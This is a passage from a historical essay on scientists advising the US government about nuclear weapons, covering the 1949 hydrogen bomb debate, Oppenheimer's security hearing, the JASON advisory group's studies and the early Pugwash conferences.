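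The General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended producing more bomb material, developing atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continuing work on the "booster", an ordinary atomic bomb made stronger by a little fusion fuel. But all eight members opposed an all-out effort to build the Super. They warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that many tests might be needed. They also judged that a determined program had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They asked the government to declassify enough for the president to explain its policy to the public.

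The members disagreed about how binding the refusal should be. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States never to build the weapon, whatever the Soviet Union did. They wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide", because its size had no limit and its only distinctive use was to destroy a vast area. If the Soviets built one and used it, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with atomic bombs. They doubted that American work on the weapon would deter the Soviets from trying to build one, and thought it by no means certain that the Soviets would succeed within ten years. They also argued that the United States, by refusing, could set an example that limited "the totality of war".

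Fermi and Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made their refusal conditional. They wanted Truman to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would need no inspectors, because the United States could probably detect a foreign test from outside, and in the meantime it would have its atomic bombs. Both groups had one weekend to write, and Galison and Bernstein point out that neither explained why America would or would not need the weapon if the Soviets had it, or why the committee, which had accepted slow work on the Super since 1947, now wanted none.

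Lee DuBridge, a physicist and one of the six, made the military case more carefully in December. A Super would release about 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb, but the area of destruction grows only with the two-thirds power of the energy:

1,000^(2/3) = 100

The Super would destroy about 100 times the area that an atomic bomb would. But few real targets were that large, and DuBridge thought thirty atomic bombs could do the same job. Each Super would use fissionable material and reactor time that could otherwise produce eight atomic bombs. This gave the Super an advantage of nearly four to one, which he reduced to two or three to one to allow for other costs. The Super would therefore do somewhat more damage for the resources it used, but it would hardly be revolutionary.

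McMahon had used a similar comparison in a letter to Truman to reach the opposite conclusion. He asked what the moral difference was between one Super and 143 atomic bombs that could destroy the same 1,000 square miles. The committee's best reply was that the Super was useful only against whole cities, while atomic bombs had other uses. But the American stockpile was also meant largely for cities, and the committee wanted to enlarge it.

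### Truman's decision

The five commissioners voted three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb at that time. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), sent to Truman on November 9, they agreed that the Soviets could probably build one in about the same time as the United States, and that Supers might not greatly increase the area America could destroy in retaliation by 1956. The two dissenters, Strauss and Gordon Dean, proposed first approaching Moscow about arms control through secret channels, then developing the bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

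Opponents of restraint had more success in the following weeks. On November 23, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) advised that a Soviet monopoly on the hydrogen bomb would be "intolerable" and that American restraint would not stop other countries from developing it. Two days later, Strauss wrote to Truman that a government of atheists would not give up the weapon on moral grounds. His *Letter to President Harry S Truman* also quoted a June 1945 recommendation by Oppenheimer, Fermi and the rest of the Scientific Panel that the government study fusion weapons.

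Truman asked three men to advise him on whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb: Lilienthal, who opposed it; Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, who wanted it; and Acheson, now Secretary of State, whom Truman trusted. Acheson heard Oppenheimer out privately and afterwards asked an aide how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Oppenheimer then gave up a plan to appeal to Truman directly. The three men met once in December and again on January 31, 1950, when they recommended going ahead, though Lilienthal agreed reluctantly. They saw Truman the same day, and he approved their recommendation in seven minutes.

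Truman (1950), in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, told the public that he had directed the commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal had suggested the word "continue" to make clear that the work was not new. Officially, Truman had approved only a program to find out whether the bomb was possible. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the strategic review he ordered that day, quotes a recommendation that the government consider whether such a program would prejudge the larger decisions. The program soon did prejudge them. The day after the announcement, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. On March 10 he secretly approved preparations to produce hydrogen bombs, before anyone knew how to build one.

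### Why the committee lost

The committee's members had clearances, fame and a legal right to advise, but only on scientific and technical matters. They had told the government that the hydrogen bomb would probably work. Their case against building it was mainly moral and diplomatic, and on those questions Truman had a Secretary of State, generals and his own views. Officials had needed physicists to judge Frisch and Peierls's physics in 1940, but they didn't need them to judge whether Stalin would follow an American example of restraint.

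The committee's request was also harder to grant than its opponents' request. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* describes the advocates' argument that giving up the weapon meant at best choosing to become a second-class power, and at worst surrendering. Truman faced attacks over the communist victory in China, and one Democrat on the Joint Committee threatened to denounce him in Congress if he did not approve the bomb. The head of the Military Liaison Committee could not see why anyone should object to speeding up a program that already existed.

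The members did little to overcome these disadvantages. They sent their report to Lilienthal, whose influence was fading, and most of them went home. Rabi later regretted leaving so quickly and complained that the other side had broken the rules by lobbying. Oppenheimer lobbied too, but through official channels, while Lawrence and his allies approached anyone with power who would listen. By late January two of the three commissioners who had voted against the bomb were wavering.

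Secrecy kept the committee from using the methods that had worked in 1945. In November, Senator Johnson, co-sponsor of the May–Johnson bill, let slip on television that the government was working on a superbomb, and on November 18 the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page. Truman then forbade government employees and scientific advisers to discuss it publicly. The movement that had fought the May–Johnson bill was still active. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) for November 30 reported a chapter's proposal that American negotiators stop presenting their control plan as take-it-or-leave-it. But the scientists who knew most about the Super could not join the public debate. Scientists who weren't advisers were still free to speak, and in January 1950 one of them, Harold Urey, who had gone with Szilard to see Byrnes in 1945, publicly called for building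 the bomb.

Robert Bacher, a former commissioner, implied afterwards that an open debate might have changed the result. There is limited support for this in the polls. Around the time of the announcement, 73 percent of Americans approved of trying to build the bomb and 18 percent did not, but they were almost evenly divided over whether to seek an agreement with the Soviets first. By March, 68 percent wanted to seek one first. Open debate might have won the delay that Fermi and Rabi wanted, but probably not the outright refusal that the committee's majority wanted. Galison and Bernstein call Truman's decision virtually inevitable, given his inclinations, his worries about Congress and his respect for Acheson.

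Scientists could still decline to work on the hydrogen bomb. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos during the war, refused to join, and the laboratory's director complained that the lack of enthusiasm from men like Oppenheimer was making it hard to recruit others. This resistance did not last. Fermi went to work on the bomb after Truman's decision, and Bethe followed after the Korean War broke out. The worst obstacle was technical, as calculations in 1950 showed that the existing design would probably fail. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that worked.

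### The 1952 proposal to postpone the test

In April 1952 Acheson appointed five consultants on disarmament, with Oppenheimer as chairman and Vannevar Bush among the members. They soon proposed postponing the first full test of a hydrogen device, due on November 1, while the United States sought a ban on such tests. Like Fermi and Rabi's pledge, the ban would need no inspectors. A successful American test would prove to Soviet scientists that the weapon was possible and push them to match it. Bush also told Acheson that it was improper to test the device days before an election and leave the next president in a more dangerous world.

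Paul Nitze, Acheson's chief planner, replied that the Soviets could use a ban to catch up and then break it. In October senior officials quickly rejected the panel's idea, and Robert Lovett, by then Secretary of Defense, suggested destroying the papers about it. Truman never saw the proposal. The test went ahead on schedule and destroyed the island where the device stood.

The same panel had more success with its final report in January 1953, which urged the government to tell Americans more about the arms race. President Eisenhower liked this idea, which led to a plan for a public information campaign and contributed to his "Atoms for Peace" speech that December. The panel had meant greater openness to support disarmament, but Eisenhower did not adopt that goal.

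### Would the Soviet Union have built it anyway?

The Soviet Union was already studying hydrogen bombs in the late 1940s and gave them high priority at about the same time as the United States. It tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The committee's majority had doubted that the Soviets would succeed within a decade, which was too hopeful. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design both bombs, later wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have kept working in either case. The majority's advice probably would not have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

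Delaying the hydrogen bomb would not necessarily have been reckless, because the American lead left some room to wait. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued much later that the United States may have missed a chance to head off the race. In November 1952 it tested an ordinary atomic bomb of about 500 kilotons, slightly more powerful than the Soviet bomb of August 1953. If the Americans had waited until that Soviet test, they would still have had a large stockpile and a bomb as powerful as the Soviet one. They would have been in more danger if Soviet scientists had gone on to the larger design while the American program was starting from nothing. Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge carried less of this risk, since the Americans could resume work as soon as the Soviets refused it. The pledge would probably have failed to stop the race, but the Americans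 would have lost little by trying it.

### Oppenheimer's security hearing

Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953. That November William Borden, who had been McMahon's chief aide, accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, partly because Oppenheimer had opposed the hydrogen bomb. In December the commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Kenneth Nichols, the officer who had handled the Szilard petition in 1945 and was now the commission's general manager, signed the charges. They covered Oppenheimer's left-wing friends before the war and his lying to security officers in 1943 about a friend who had approached him on behalf of Soviet intelligence. Another charge was that he had kept opposing the hydrogen bomb after Truman's decision.

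A board of three heard the case in April and May 1954. All eight witnesses who testified against Oppenheimer had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949, but five other supporters, including the mathematician John von Neumann, spoke for him. Teller told the board that he would like to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understood better, and therefore trust more". He also claimed that with Oppenheimer's moral support in 1945, the country could have had the bomb about four years sooner. Bethe thought this was nonsense, because the design that worked had depended on an unpredictable inspiration of Teller's.

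The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the majority cited his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commission upheld the decision by four votes to one in late June, just before the clearance would have expired anyway. Its majority relied on his lies and associations and denied that it was punishing his opinions. Henry Smyth, the only scientist among the commissioners, dissented. In 2022 the Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, voided the commission's decision because the process had been unfair.

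Oppenheimer had lied in 1943, but the government had known about it for years while it relied on his advice. The lie became disqualifying after he had made powerful enemies. Other advisers could conclude that secret advice they gave on a committee, at the government's request, could be used as evidence against them years later. Bush told the board that it should not be judging a man for expressing strong opinions. Strauss had seen by 1950 that such fear could be useful. When the Fuchs case broke that year, he told the director of the FBI that it would make many physicists "very careful of what they say publicly".

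Nobody can count the advisers who held back after 1954, but the hearing did not drive the other dissenters out of government. Rabi, who had signed the harshest section of the 1949 report and testified for Oppenheimer, had already succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the General Advisory Committee and stayed in the post until 1956. Many physicists shunned Teller for the rest of his life because of his testimony.

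## 1957 to the present: Presidential science advisers and the JASON group

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, three years after Oppenheimer lost his clearance. Six weeks after the launch, President Eisenhower gave scientists a standing committee that reported directly to him, the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its members could reach him without going through an economist, a judge or an ambassador. The committee had 16 members, according to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington*.

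The science advisory committee's access depended on the president's goodwill. By the end of the Johnson administration, members could no longer eat in the White House dining hall, and two of Nixon's three science advisers resigned because they felt useless. Some members also publicly opposed missile defense and then the supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted the government to build. A White House staffer asked, "Who in the hell do those science bastards think they are?" Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, and because the president was its only client, nobody else could keep it going.

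JASON, another group that grew out of the alarm over Sputnik, has never had direct access to a president, but it has lasted more than 60 years. Its members, who call themselves Jasons, are mostly professors who spend part of each summer answering technical questions for the Pentagon and other agencies. It began with physicists at Berkeley who were tired of defense contractors taking most of the money from their summer consulting and planned a company called Theoretical Physics Incorporated. The physicist Charles Townes persuaded them to work instead through the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did Pentagon studies. Herbert York, by then in charge of all Pentagon research, approved $250,000, and about 20 physicists joined in early 1960. The wife of one founder named the group after the Greek hero.

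### How JASON works

JASON chooses its own members, who can stay as long as they like unless its management asks them to leave. Ann Finkbeiner (2011), in *JASON past, present, and future*, contrasts them with the Defense Department's other scientific advisers, who are chosen by the department and often come from the defense industry. All JASON members have top-secret clearances. In 2004 they earned $850 a day, about a tenth of what industry would have paid them. Most have university posts, so losing a sponsor does not threaten their livelihoods.

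A JASON study begins with a question from a government agency. JASON insists that the question be specific and answerable, and it does not advise on policy. A nonprofit research organization, currently the MITRE Corporation, handles the contracts, travel and secure offices. The Pentagon signs a general contract with MITRE, and any agency can then order a particular study under it. The members meet briefly in Washington in spring and fall, and for about six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California. There they hear classified briefings, work through the physics or biology in small teams, argue about it and write their reports.

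JASON produces about 12 to 15 reports a year, according to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, and its sponsors are free to ignore them. Half to three-quarters of the studies are classified, and agencies sometimes withhold unclassified ones too. For example, the Department of Agriculture refused to release a 2016 report on estimating crop production.

In the 1960s JASON had more freedom to choose its questions than it did later. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), set aside a block of money each year, and the Jasons decided what to study after hearing briefings on the military's problems. By 2011, according to its incoming head, the biochemist Gerald Joyce, the group worked on billable hours and its budget equaled the combined cost of its studies. A group funded this way has little room to investigate something no agency has asked about. Two of JASON's best-known studies began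 under the older arrangement, in the summer of 1966.

### The electronic barrier in Vietnam

By 1966 the United States had been bombing North Vietnam for a year without stopping the flow of soldiers and supplies to the south. The bombing troubled many Jasons, who hoped to help the country find a way out. The defense analyst Seymour Deitchman, in *An Insider’s Account*, recalled that George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, asked Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, whether he would welcome a study. McNamara agreed. Deitchman worked on the study, but he wrote his account nearly 40 years later and warned that his memory might be faulty.

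The Jasons asked whether the bombing, and the wider strategy of wearing the enemy down, was working. They also asked whether a barrier could stop the infiltration and so reduce the pressure to bomb the north. They found that the North Vietnamese repaired the bomb damage as fast as American aircraft caused it. Deitchman added a short paper arguing that the enemy started most of the fighting and could therefore keep its losses in line with its recruitment.

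To design a barrier, the group had to locate the supply trails through Laos, which it pieced together from reconnaissance reports, prisoners' statements and French colonial documents, some from the 1890s. Richard Garwin listed more than 30 ways to defeat a physical barrier, so the group proposed an electronic one. Aircraft would scatter small noisemakers on the trails and microphones in the trees. When someone set off a noisemaker, the microphones would signal a circling aircraft, which would relay the signal to a computer center, where operators would call in an airstrike. Deitchman and five Jasons had devised the basic scheme in one afternoon that spring.

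John McNaughton, an assistant secretary who helped McNamara plan the war, was unhappy with the part about the bombing. The data on casualties and infiltration were too poor to show whether he had a winning strategy, and according to Deitchman he concluded that the study had failed instead of rethinking the strategy. McNamara was more interested in the barrier. In September he met some of the Jasons at a house on Cape Cod and decided to go ahead with it, although they had told him it had about one chance in twenty of working. According to Palladium, the Jasons thought the barrier needed more study first.

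The sensors were unreliable in Vietnam, and the air force resented having a computer operator tell it what to bomb. They proved more useful in early 1968 at Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base, where artillery officers used them to find enemy troops. One Marine officer later told Congress that American casualties there would have been twice as high without them. The Jasons had wanted the barrier to replace the bombing, but it gave the military a new way to aim it instead. McNamara accepted their view that the bombing was failing, and copied lines from a JASON report into a memorandum to President Johnson. Johnson kept bombing until November 1968, months after McNamara had left office. McNamara had failed to convince him, and JASON had no other channel to the president.

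The members were never united about the war. Steven Weinberg recalled in *What is JASON?* that some saw it as a purely military problem that their expertise might help with, while others thought it was a nasty business best ended by winning. Freeman Dyson later insisted that the barrier was the work of a separate group in Massachusetts that called itself JASON East. That is hard to accept, because Deitchman names several Jasons who designed the barrier with him and places the main work at JASON's own summer study in Santa Barbara.

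The Pentagon Papers brought JASON unwelcome publicity. Opponents of the Vietnam War called members baby killers outside their homes, and someone set fire to one member's garage. At Columbia University, 49 faculty members signed a petition demanding that JASON members leave either the group or the university. Several members left JASON, including the astrophysicist Edwin Salpeter, who no longer wanted any association with the government. Freeman Dyson stayed, having learned from his work for the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command during the Second World War that the worse a government behaved, the more he needed to talk to it.

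### Tactical nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia

Four Jasons also spent part of 1966 on a study meant to keep nuclear weapons out of the Vietnam War. Dyson said in a 1998 Web of Stories interview, *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, that the study began when they heard General Maxwell Taylor, an adviser to Johnson, remark at a cocktail party that it might be fun to drop a nuclear weapon now and then to see what the other side would do. Deitchman had heard similar talk among military planners, who thought "a few nukes" might close the mountain passes into Laos. He suspected that McNamara wanted the idea examined too.

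In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and two colleagues (1967) studied the military consequences if the United States used nuclear weapons there against military targets only. They deliberately left out moral judgments. They spent three man-months on the work, relied largely on existing war games, and called almost all of their conclusions tentative.

Nuclear weapons had looked useful in the war games because the games pitted large forces against each other in intense battles lasting a few days. In two of the games, each nuclear strike caused about 100 enemy casualties. Soldiers moving in small groups under forest cover would rarely offer so large a target, and they were harder to find than to destroy. In one army exercise, a reconnaissance aircraft made eight flights over targets that included a tank company and an artillery battery, and its crew found none of them.

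Nuclear explosions could block a trail by knocking down the forest around it, but the four men pointed out that a tree can only be blown down once. They guessed that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day. At that rate, 50,000 men could clear about 95 miles a day and reopen a substantial part of the network in a month or two. Replacing the existing air campaign against supply lines with nuclear strikes would take about 3,000 weapons a year.

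American troops were much better targets because they were crowded into 14 bases that enemy soldiers could approach on foot. Dyson and his colleagues estimated that about 100 ten-kiloton weapons, launched from just outside the bases, would essentially destroy America's ability to fight in Vietnam. The Soviet Union could spare that many, though its known weapons were heavy and getting them south could take months. Dyson and his colleagues also wrote that the political effects of using nuclear weapons first would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic," as quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*.

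Deitchman returned to a Pentagon job that fall and heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons. He inferred that McNamara had stopped it after the study. But Deitchman could not remember McNamara discussing the nuclear study at all, and Harold Brown, who had directed Pentagon research until about then, was sure he had never been briefed on it. In February 1968 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs still asked the Pacific command to look at nuclear options for relieving Khe Sanh. Dyson and colleagues had noted that military experts already widely agreed that nuclear weapons would not bring an advantage worth the political cost. Dyson said he did not know whether the report had any effect. The report at least gave opponents of nuclear use a military argument, which generals would have found harder to dismiss than the moral case that the General Advisory Committee's majority had made against the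 hydrogen bomb.

The study also hurt its authors. Its title was unclassified but its contents were secret, so people who saw the title assumed that the four had recommended using the weapons. Weinberg could not explain what was in it until the Pentagon declassified it. That happened 19 years after the Nautilus Institute requested it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*.

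### The 1995 study of nuclear testing

JASON more plausibly influenced President Clinton's decision on nuclear testing. In 1995 governments were negotiating a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests but had not agreed whether it would allow very small ones. Some American officials wanted to keep testing at several hundred tons of explosive power, which they said was needed to be sure aging weapons still worked. The Department of Energy asked JASON how much tests of various sizes would add to confidence in the existing stockpile.

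The answer depended on the primary, the fission bomb that sets off a modern weapon's second stage. A little fusion gas boosts the primary's explosion. If age or a change in manufacturing weakened the primary too much, the second stage would fail.

Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist and JASON member since 1960, chaired the study. He recruited four coauthors with long careers at the weapons laboratories, three of them bomb designers. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) reviewed the test history and safety margins of every weapon type that the United States planned to keep. It also examined past defects that had needed a nuclear test to resolve, and traced most of them to incomplete design work that had since been corrected. It then considered what tests of each size could add.

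| Size of test (TNT equivalent) | What it could show | JASON's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4 pounds | Whether a weapon is safe if its explosive goes off by accident | No present or expected need |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of the fission process, before boosting | Partial and possibly misleading |
| Up to about 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites | Some value, but only if tests continued indefinitely |
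| Above about 10,000 tons | Whether a repair to a seriously defective weapon works | Needed only in an emergency, after leaving the treaty |

The case was strongest for tests of up to 500 tons. But a test in 1996 would not show whether a primary rebuilt twenty years later was sound, so testing would have to continue for as long as the United States kept the weapons. A test ban would then become a limit on the size of tests. Drell and colleagues thought that inspecting the weapons, replacing aging parts and adjusting the boost gas deserved higher priority than these tests. They concluded that the United States could accept a permanent ban as long as the treaty let it withdraw to protect a supreme national interest.

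A few weeks later, Garwin (1995), one of the coauthors, reported in *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing* that the group had agreed on its summary by July 16, and that Drell then briefed senior officials and the heads of the three weapons laboratories. On August 4, a senator who wanted $50 million for very small tests read a passage from the summary out of context on the Senate floor. The Department of Energy responded by releasing the whole summary that day. On August 11, Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size.

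In *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, Clinton (1995) thanked the officials who had reviewed the issue. In a written statement the same day, he said that the Secretary of Energy and the laboratory directors had assured him they could maintain the weapons without testing. He did not mention JASON, but Drell had just briefed those directors, and Clinton kept the option to withdraw that JASON had recommended. Finkbeiner credits the JASON study with allowing the Clinton administration to sign the treaty.

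Clinton had ordered a program to maintain the weapons without testing almost two years earlier, and France had announced a position on small tests similar to his the day before he spoke. JASON therefore probably did not give him the goal. Its study answered a technical objection when he had to respond to it. Bomb designers had helped write the study, so officials could hardly call it uninformed.

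### How long plutonium pits last

A pit is the plutonium core of a primary. Radioactive decay slowly damages the plutonium, so the government needs to know how long pits will last before it decides how many new ones to make. Congress passed a law for the 2005 budget year that required JASON to review the question. The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories had estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years, according to the government announcement quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2006). The campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs (2006) said the Department of Energy's original estimate was 45 years.

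JASON checked the laboratories' assessment of the pits rather than running its own experiments. The assessment combined records of old nuclear tests, laboratory measurements and computer simulations. JASON judged the method sound and concluded that most types of primary had minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. The laboratories had proposed or begun remedies for the rest.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the weapons, published the result on November 29, 2006. Congress also canceled a proposed factory for 125 to 450 pits a year in 2006, but other objections probably mattered more, because the finding came so late in the year. The finding did more damage to the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design the Bush administration wanted partly because of doubts about the old weapons. Finkbeiner writes that JASON's work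 helped to doom it.

Officials later used JASON's advice to support making new pits. In a short letter to the NNSA in November 2019, JASON complained that the laboratories had not given enough priority to research on plutonium aging, and urged the government to resume making pits "as expeditiously as possible" as insurance. NNSA (2020) passed the letter to Congress, agreed with it and described the agency's plan to make at least 80 pits a year. The agency had adopted that plan in 2018, so the letter cannot have caused it.

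In March 2026 JASON finished another study that Congress had ordered. *Plutonium Aging* (2026) concluded that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes seen so far did not call present performance into question. It still recommended building the capacity to make pits in case later problems required it, so supporters and critics of the factories can both cite it accurately. The NNSA released a summary in August and withheld the rest. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, thinks the finding may weaken the agency's case for hurrying to make new pits.

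### Attempts to end the arrangement

JASON chooses its own members, which has annoyed some of its sponsors. In 2002 DARPA, which supplied nearly half of the group's budget and held its main contract, told it to admit three people. JASON replied that they did not meet its standards, and DARPA ended the relationship. After many calls within the Pentagon, a more senior research office took over the contract. JASON had risked going out of business by refusing, but its advice would have lost much of its value if it had accepted members on a sponsor's orders.

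That research office dropped JASON in 2019. Steven Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, reported that officials had invited bids for a new five-year contract, then withdrew the invitation on March 28, three days before the existing contract expired. They offered to pay for a single study instead, which would have left other agencies unable to order their own. The Pentagon said the decision made "economic sense", although JASON cost it about $7 million a year out of a budget of $700 billion. Palladium speculates that Michael Griffin, the head of the office, wanted to remove a rival source of advice because he had clashed with JASON over missile defense in the 1980s. Pentagon officials never gave a fuller explanation.

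The NNSA had JASON studies under way and stepped in to pay for them, awarding MITRE an eight-month, $5 million contract in June (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies*, 2019). In December Congress directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with the group. The Pentagon then requested no money for it, so Congress added $3 million the following year. JASON survived because other agencies and members of Congress also used its work.

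JASON was still active in 2026, with about 70 members. In March, the Pentagon research office that had tried to drop the group placed a one-year order worth up to $7 million for MITRE to run it, according to HigherGov (2026), a database of federal contracts. MITRE's underlying contract was due to expire on August 27. In May, the Pentagon began looking for a nonprofit or university research center to manage the group under a new contract, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*.

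### Does independent access improve decisions?

JASON's defenders argue that officials need advisers who can see the secrets and have nothing to lose by giving an unwelcome answer. An agency's own advisory board may be too polite to reject a favorite technology and recommend more research instead. One sponsor told Finkbeiner that giving JASON an unworkable technology was like throwing raw meat to a lion. The Pentagon killed a project to put an electric rail gun on army tanks after JASON found that nobody could make the gun small enough. Peter Zimmerman, a State Department arms control official, spent $20,000 on a JASON review of a proposed bomb that would use the metal hafnium and be enormously powerful but only the size of a hand grenade. The reviewers found fatal flaws, and Congress soon ended the program.

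These examples are stronger evidence of the quality of JASON's advice than of its influence. An official who orders such a review often already doubts the project, and JASON's answer helps that official win the argument, which is still useful because the project might otherwise have survived. But JASON does not formally track what happens to its studies, most of which go into classified programs, and the estimates of money saved come from its members and satisfied clients.

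Critics object that the sponsors choose the questions. An agency can ask JASON how long a warhead will last without asking whether the country needs it. JASON's refusal to advise on policy narrows its work further. In 1995 it assumed that the United States would keep a nuclear deterrent and design no new weapons, and it advised on testing within those limits. Its advice still mattered because Clinton's choice depended partly on the technical question the Department of Energy had asked.

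The Jasons had largely chosen their Vietnam topics themselves, so control over the questions would not have solved the problem they met there. McNamara still built the device they thought would probably fail, while the bombing they thought futile went on. A client can adopt a new tool that advisers propose and ignore their doubts about the purpose it serves. Benjamin Wilson's criticism that elite science advisers ended up protecting existing structures fits this case well. It fits the testing study less well, since that study helped a president give up nuclear tests that parts of the nuclear weapons establishment wanted to keep.

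Sponsors can also misuse JASON's name. In 1989 the group reviewed Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to destroy enemy missiles by ramming them with a swarm of small satellites. Pentagon officials released a summary stating that JASON had "endorsed the concept" and announced a much larger budget. Members, including the chairman, then told reporters that the Pentagon had overstated their support and that an enemy could defeat the system cheaply. Their clearances had let them see that the summary was misleading, and their independence made it less risky to object. The officials in charge were furious, and the chairman tried to soften his remarks. The government ended the program in 1993, but by then the Soviet Union had collapsed, so JASON's objections may have had little effect on the decision.

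## 1957–1988: Pugwash and unofficial talks between American and Soviet scientists

While JASON's members advised one government, scientists from both sides of the Cold War tried to influence their governments by first talking to each other. They met at the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in 1957. The conferences are the best-known example of Track II diplomacy, unofficial talks between people from rival states who can report back to their governments. Bohr had suggested something similar in September 1944, when he told Roosevelt that scientists who had trusted one another before the war could prepare the ground for the statesmen.

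### From the Lucky Dragon to Pugwash

The conferences grew out of alarm over fallout, the radioactive debris of a nuclear explosion. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and the explosion was much larger than the bomb's designers had expected. Fallout sickened the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone, and one man died. Von Hippel estimates in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025) that half of the radioactivity came down locally and the rest spread around the world over several years.

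In July 1955 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto against nuclear war that Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Russell worked closely on it with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had defeated Szilard's attempt at secrecy in 1939 by publishing his results. The youngest signatory was Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos in 1944. The manifesto called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, paid for the first meeting and held it at his house in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. Twenty-two scientists came from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China.

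According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018), a small committee chose whom to invite to the meetings. Its members included Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch, the main drafter of the Franck Report. People came as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They talked in private, then published a statement of their main findings and some broad recommendations. By 1962 a conference could attract 175 people.

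Pugwash was nearly always short of money. Eaton's friendliness towards Soviet leaders led American conservatives to attack the conferences as communist, so the organizers broke with him and had to look for other donors. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019), which summarizes a study of Pugwash by the historian Paul Rubinson, reports that the American group wanted a budget of $50,000 in 1963 but in most years made do with about half that.

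### How private talk could reach governments

Mikhail Millionshchikov, the physicist who led the Soviet group in the 1960s, wrote in a 1972 report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences that Pugwash brought together "people who know the problems well and who can unofficially inform those government bodies" that dealt with them. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found the report in a Moscow archive and quotes it in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023).

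Such talks can influence policy by spreading ideas. A participant invents a proposal or hears one from the other side, accepts it, takes it home and persuades an official, who then has to win the argument within the government. The proposal can fail at any of these steps.

Talks can also build trust. People who meet repeatedly learn whether their counterparts mean what they say, and governments can use these relationships to pass messages. According to British Pugwash, a 1967 meeting that Henry Kissinger attended prepared a secret channel through French members to Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader. President Johnson and Robert McNamara supported it, and McNamara later said it laid the foundation for the Paris peace talks. Trust also helps ideas spread. If an American says a Soviet weapon will make the Soviet Union less safe, a Soviet listener has good reason to suspect a trick unless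 he knows the speaker well.

Soviet participants could do more with what they learned than American ones could. Evangelista argues that Soviet leaders respected scientists and so gave a few of them privileged access, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups for their government's attention. Spencer (2007), in *Pugwash and the Bomb*, likewise concludes that the West influenced the East more than the reverse. Pugwash also stood out because American and Soviet scientists had almost no other chance to discuss security. Evangelista notes that Chinese and American scientists have far more contact, which probably makes any single set of meetings, such as the current talks on AI, less distinctive.

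The Soviet state decided which scientists could attend and sent minders with them. In *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, an interview with Spencer, Rotblat recalled that a KGB man came to the first conference as a translator and altered what the head of the Soviet delegation said. Rabinowitch, who had grown up in St. Petersburg, kept pointing out the changes. *Party, Peers, Publicity*, by Fabian Lüscher, studies the overlapping loyalties of these early delegates. They had to depart from their government's line sometimes for Western colleagues to keep taking them seriously, but they could lose their places if they contradicted it too openly.

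The American participants weren't completely independent either. Some stayed in close touch with the White House, partly so that the Soviets would take them seriously. In the early 1960s the State Department barred members of one official advisory board from pursuing bilateral talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*.

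### Pauling, Sakharov and the 1963 test ban

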